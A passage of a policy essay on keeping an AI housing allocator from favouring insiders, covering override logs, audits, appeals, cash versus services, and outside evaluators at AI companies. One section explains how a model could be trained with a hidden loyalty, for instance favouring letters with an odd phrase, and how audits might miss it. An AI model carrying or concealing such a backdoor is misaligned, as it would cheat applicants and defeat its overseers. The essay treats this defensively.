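India's information law has survived, but in 2019 parliament let the central government set the pay and terms of office of the commissioners who enforce it. Until then, the law had guaranteed them five-year terms. A commissioner whose job depends on the government may be slower to fine its officials.

The Soviet Union also had inspectors. The Party's control commission investigated factory managers who traded glass for fish, but it answered to the same leadership that kept a reserve of vehicles for petitioners it liked. An audit would have found little wrong with the reserve's paperwork, because Molotov and his deputies were authorised to give the vehicles to anyone they chose.

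## How could an AI allocator be kept from creating a privileged class?

A city that wanted an AI allocator without a reserve like Molotov's would have to decide who may authorise what before buying any software. It would then need a safeguard at each of the five points where insiders can interfere: setting the goals, keeping the records, overriding decisions, handing over the goods, and running the system.

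### From the goals to the keys

An elected council, or another body that voters or courts can hold to account, should set the goals. It would publish the conditions and their weights before anyone applied. O'Neill and colleagues want citizens' assemblies to help set AI policy, and an assembly could debate housing rules too.

Councillors could still write a category to suit their friends. To expose this, the city could run each proposed rule on last year's applications and publish who would have moved up. If a new category helped eleven families and nine of them worked for the same ministry, people could ask why before the vote. Officials could also keep some flats away from the rule altogether, which a simple count would reveal:

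flats completed = flats allocated by the rule + flats given by override + flats still empty

If the builders finished 105 flats and the housing office can account for only 100, somebody is holding back five.

Each family should be able to see its own file, get a message whenever someone changes it, and have mistakes corrected. Stanford's residents could then have noticed the missing department. But people seldom report errors in their own favour. If a clerk records a friend's room as smaller than it is, the friend is unlikely to complain. Inspectors have to look for those errors by measuring the homes of families who are about to receive flats.

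The city should log every override with the reason and the name of the official who ordered it, and publish the log without the families' names. To make it harder for a minister to have an entry deleted later, the system can give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the code before it. If anyone alters or deletes an old entry, all the later codes change, and a court that has kept yesterday's code will see that it no longer matches. The codes can't reveal an override that nobody entered, or one that officials disguised as an ordinary record, as in Zhengzhou. Inspectors might find those by comparing the files with the families' real circumstances.

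The people who hand out goods can ignore the allocation list, as American organ procurement organisations did. Someone from outside the housing office should therefore visit the flats and check who lives there. Corrupt officials could befriend the inspector, or move the family on the list in for a week. A second visit months later by a different inspector would probably expose both tricks.

Nobody should be able to both write a change to the AI allocator and approve it. A contractor could write the change, the city could test it, and an independent auditor could keep a copy of the approved version and rerun real cases on it. If the auditor's results differ from the city's, somebody may be running an unapproved version. Language models can give different answers to the same case, so the auditor would have to run each case several times. A minister who appointed the contractor, the testers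 and the auditor could defeat this arrangement, but the appointments would be visible before any flat was wrongly allocated.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

An allocator could match the approved version exactly and still have a hidden loyalty, because the loyalty could be part of that version. Auditors can look for it by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in a name, an employer or an address, but they have to guess which names to try. If an allocator favours one name out of 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 of them at random has a 10 percent chance of finding it. Auditors would do better to start with people who could have arranged the loyalty, such as the contractor's owners, the engineers, senior officials and their relatives.

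The city could also hide names from the allocator. A plotter might get around this by training the model to favor letters that contain an odd phrase. To prevent that, a model from another company could first reduce each applicant's letter to a list of facts. But that model might leave out something important, and it would become a gatekeeper itself.

None of these tests can prove that a loyalty is absent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses a related problem: whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that training may have only taught models to do well on the companies' tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that people need not rely on an auditor's opinion.

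The city could also limit what a disloyal model can do. If the AI only decides which families are in urgent need, and a public draw with numbered balls chooses among them, the model can get a favoured family into the draw but can't make that family win.

### Rival allocators, agents and appeals

A city might split its flats between two allocators from different companies, so that if one treated a family unfairly, the family would still have a chance with the other. But well-connected people would then have two systems to try to influence. The benefit would also shrink if both companies built on the same model, since the two systems might make the same mistakes. Anthropic suspected that its AI shopkeeper and the shopkeeper's AI manager had this problem.

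Competition works best when the people who receive the goods can switch allocators. If the council chooses the allocator, companies will compete to please the council instead.

People with weaker agents got worse terms in Project Deal, so a city could offer every applicant a free agent as capable as any on the market. It could also limit the advantage of a better agent by accepting one application per family in each round and ignoring repeated messages. Applicants should be able to choose who supplies their agent, because one supplied by the housing office might argue less forcefully against that office.

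People also need to be able to appeal to a human panel that can read the whole file. Its members would be new gatekeepers, so their power should be narrow. The panel could correct a record or decide that the allocator had misapplied the rule, and the applicant would then enter the next draw. If the panel could award flats directly, applicants would have a reason to get to know its members. The city should publish how often appeals succeed, and for which groups.

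### Cash, services or capital

These safeguards are needed only for goods that someone has to allocate. A government could allocate fewer goods by giving people money, or property that earns money, and letting them buy the rest. Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI rank proposals for sharing the wealth from AGI by how much control over capital they give to individuals. The table lists them from least control to most.

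| Proposal | What citizens would control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing, since the owners of the robots choose to give |
| Universal basic income | Only their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Also, through the state, a shareholder's say in companies, even ones that move abroad |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends and perhaps votes |
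| Capital with "kill switches" | Equipment that its owners can direct, shut down or even destroy |

Trammell and Ho also describe universal public services but do not rank them. Services would presumably give citizens no more control over capital than a basic income would, and less choice about what they consume. The ranking is only approximate, because a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders could.

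Cash protects people from gatekeepers in two ways. A customer treated badly by one shop can go to another. Equal payments are also easy to check. If everyone is due 1,000 dollars a month, a person who gets 900 knows that something is wrong, whereas a family that fails to get a flat can't tell whether the decision was fair.

Services work better than equal cash payments where needs differ widely. A payment that suits a healthy person would not cover cancer treatment. If a city has only a hundred good flats, giving everyone more cash will raise the rent without housing more people. A service that everyone receives, such as tap water, also gives officials little to trade for favours.

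The main argument for people owning capital, rather than relying on an income from the government, is that a government can stop paying. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that democracy and the welfare state flourished partly because industry needed workers, who could organise and strike. If robots did the work, people with a kill switch could still stop some of the machines, much as strikers withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho concede that such switches would be very dangerous if badly made. They also give the opposing argument that rich countries already support many people whose labour they do not value highly, especially the elderly, and may well continue to do so.

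Capital also has weaknesses. Replacing a payment of 12,000 dollars a year would take 300,000 dollars of shares per person if they paid 4 percent, so the government would have to hand over a great deal at the start. People might then invest badly or sell their shares, as many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply. The government could ban sales, but owners would then depend on its rules again. Shares are also worth little if courts stop enforcing property rights. O'Neill and colleagues favour public services, but they agree with the supporters of capital that redistributing income leaves differences in wealth, and therefore in power, largely untouched.

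For food, clothes and anything else that producers can make in quantity, spendable income probably protects people better than an allocator does. Owning some capital would make them less dependent on whoever sets that income. Direct provision is still better for medical care, and for housing during a shortage, and the safeguards matter most there.

### What outside evaluators may see

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside them, which gives some idea of how inspectors of an AI allocator might fare. These evaluators look for dangerous behaviour and poor safety practices rather than favouritism. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research,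 Goodfire and Transluce.

The terms differ a good deal. The table takes the Anthropic terms from Sizov (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the Transluce terms from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the Apollo terms from quotations in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

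| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators see | Roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company may remove from reports | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
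| What evaluators may say about removals | Whether they think these were justified | How these affect the conclusions | Whether these meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Its staff can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. They will report publicly what they asked for and what they got, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment for the work, though OpenAI must approve the people it sends. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, and calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

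Critics say the access at OpenAI is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

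The arrangement at Anthropic has already produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The terms have also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the same report under older terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, though it removed nothing.

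Readers still can't check everything. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. For that assessment, the company could remove any non-public information, a broader right than it had announced three weeks earlier. When a committee of the British parliament asked about the removals, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to supply the missing material because it could help other AI developers, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

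Inspectors can also belong to an access network. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The public disagreement in November is some evidence that METR can resist such ties, but a city should not depend on that. The city could give inspectors access by law, so that the housing office could not revoke it, and bar them from checking the work of friends. The city also has less need for secrecy, since a rule for allocating flats is not a trade secret. If a contractor insists on keeping its model confidential, a court could at least see the evidence in private.

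### What openness costs

If a city publishes its rules, some families will adapt to them, perhaps by inviting a cousin to stay until the room is measured or by moving their registered address, as some winners did in Wuhan. But secret rules leak to insiders first, so secrecy mainly hurts people without connections. The city can publish the rules and keep secret which homes it will inspect. Drawing lots among urgent cases also makes small lies less valuable. One extra point in a strict ranking can turn a certain refusal into a certain flat, but if a draw gives each urgent family a 40 percent chance, the same lie raises a family's chance by at most 40 percentage points.

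Privacy is a more serious limit on what can be published, because nobody should have to let the neighbours read about their tuberculosis to get a flat. The public can see totals and the reasons for decisions, listed by application number, while each family sees its own file and the inspectors see every file. Even the numbered reasons may identify someone with a rare condition in a small town, so the town would sometimes have to publish less than an outsider needs to check a case.

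Rules also fail to cover some people. A woman who has fled a violent husband may have no proof of where she lived, and a caseworker should be able to help her that night. Setting aside a few flats for emergencies would allow this, but on paper they would look much like a minister's reserve. Limits have to distinguish them from one: a fixed number of flats, a written reason for each use, a ban on giving them to relatives of staff, and a review by someone from another office. If the same kind of emergency keeps happening, the reviewers should also tell the council so that it can change the rule.

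The hardest objection is that these safeguards work only if somebody can enforce them. A ruler who controls the council, the courts and the press could publish an excellent rule and ignore it. Safeguards can still give people an earlier warning, because a ruler usually has to weaken them first. People may notice a late audit, a committee starting to meet in private or an inspector losing the protection of a fixed term months before anyone can prove that a flat went to a friend. They can act on the warning only if they can still vote the government out, sue it or strike.

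### Inspecting a hundred flats

In the earlier example, a city has 100 flats and 1,000 applicants. The council keeps four flats for emergencies. The AI reads the applications and finds 240 families in urgent need under the published rule, and a public draw gives 96 of them the remaining flats. An inspector could then make the following checks.

| Check | What the inspector compares | Warning sign |
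|---|---|---|
| Flats | Builders' records with the flats drawn, given in emergencies or left empty | More flats built than listed |
| Rule | The AI's list of urgent families with the auditor's rerun | Families who appear on only one list |
| Records | The files of winners and of some refused families with their actual homes | Winners with more space than recorded, or refused families with less |
| Overrides | The log with the codes kept by the court | A changed code or a missing reason |
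| Handover | The names drawn with the people living in the flats | Somebody else has the keys |
| Updates | Who wrote each change with who approved it | The same person did both |
| Connections | Recipients with the relatives and colleagues of officials and contractors | More connected winners than chance would explain |

The inspector can visit all 96 winning families at home before they move, but has to sample the 760 families the AI rejected. If the AI had wrongly left 38 of those 760 out of the urgent group, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time.

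The check for connections takes longer. If 50 of the applicants have ties to the people who run the system, and are no needier than the rest, about five of them should get flats. If clerks gave 20 flats to these applicants, the total would rise to about 22, too many to be plausibly due to chance. If a minister slipped in five friends, the total would rise only to about nine, and an honest process would produce nine or more about one time in twenty. After five such years, though, the total would be about 46 instead of the expected 25, and the chance of an honest process producing that many is below one in ten thousand. The inspector therefore has to keep the lists from year to year, and would still miss ties that appear in no register, such as an old friendship.

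Most of these checks should happen before anyone gets the keys. If the inspector finds at that stage that three winners had false records, the city can draw three other families, but few councils will want to evict the first three once they have moved in with their children.
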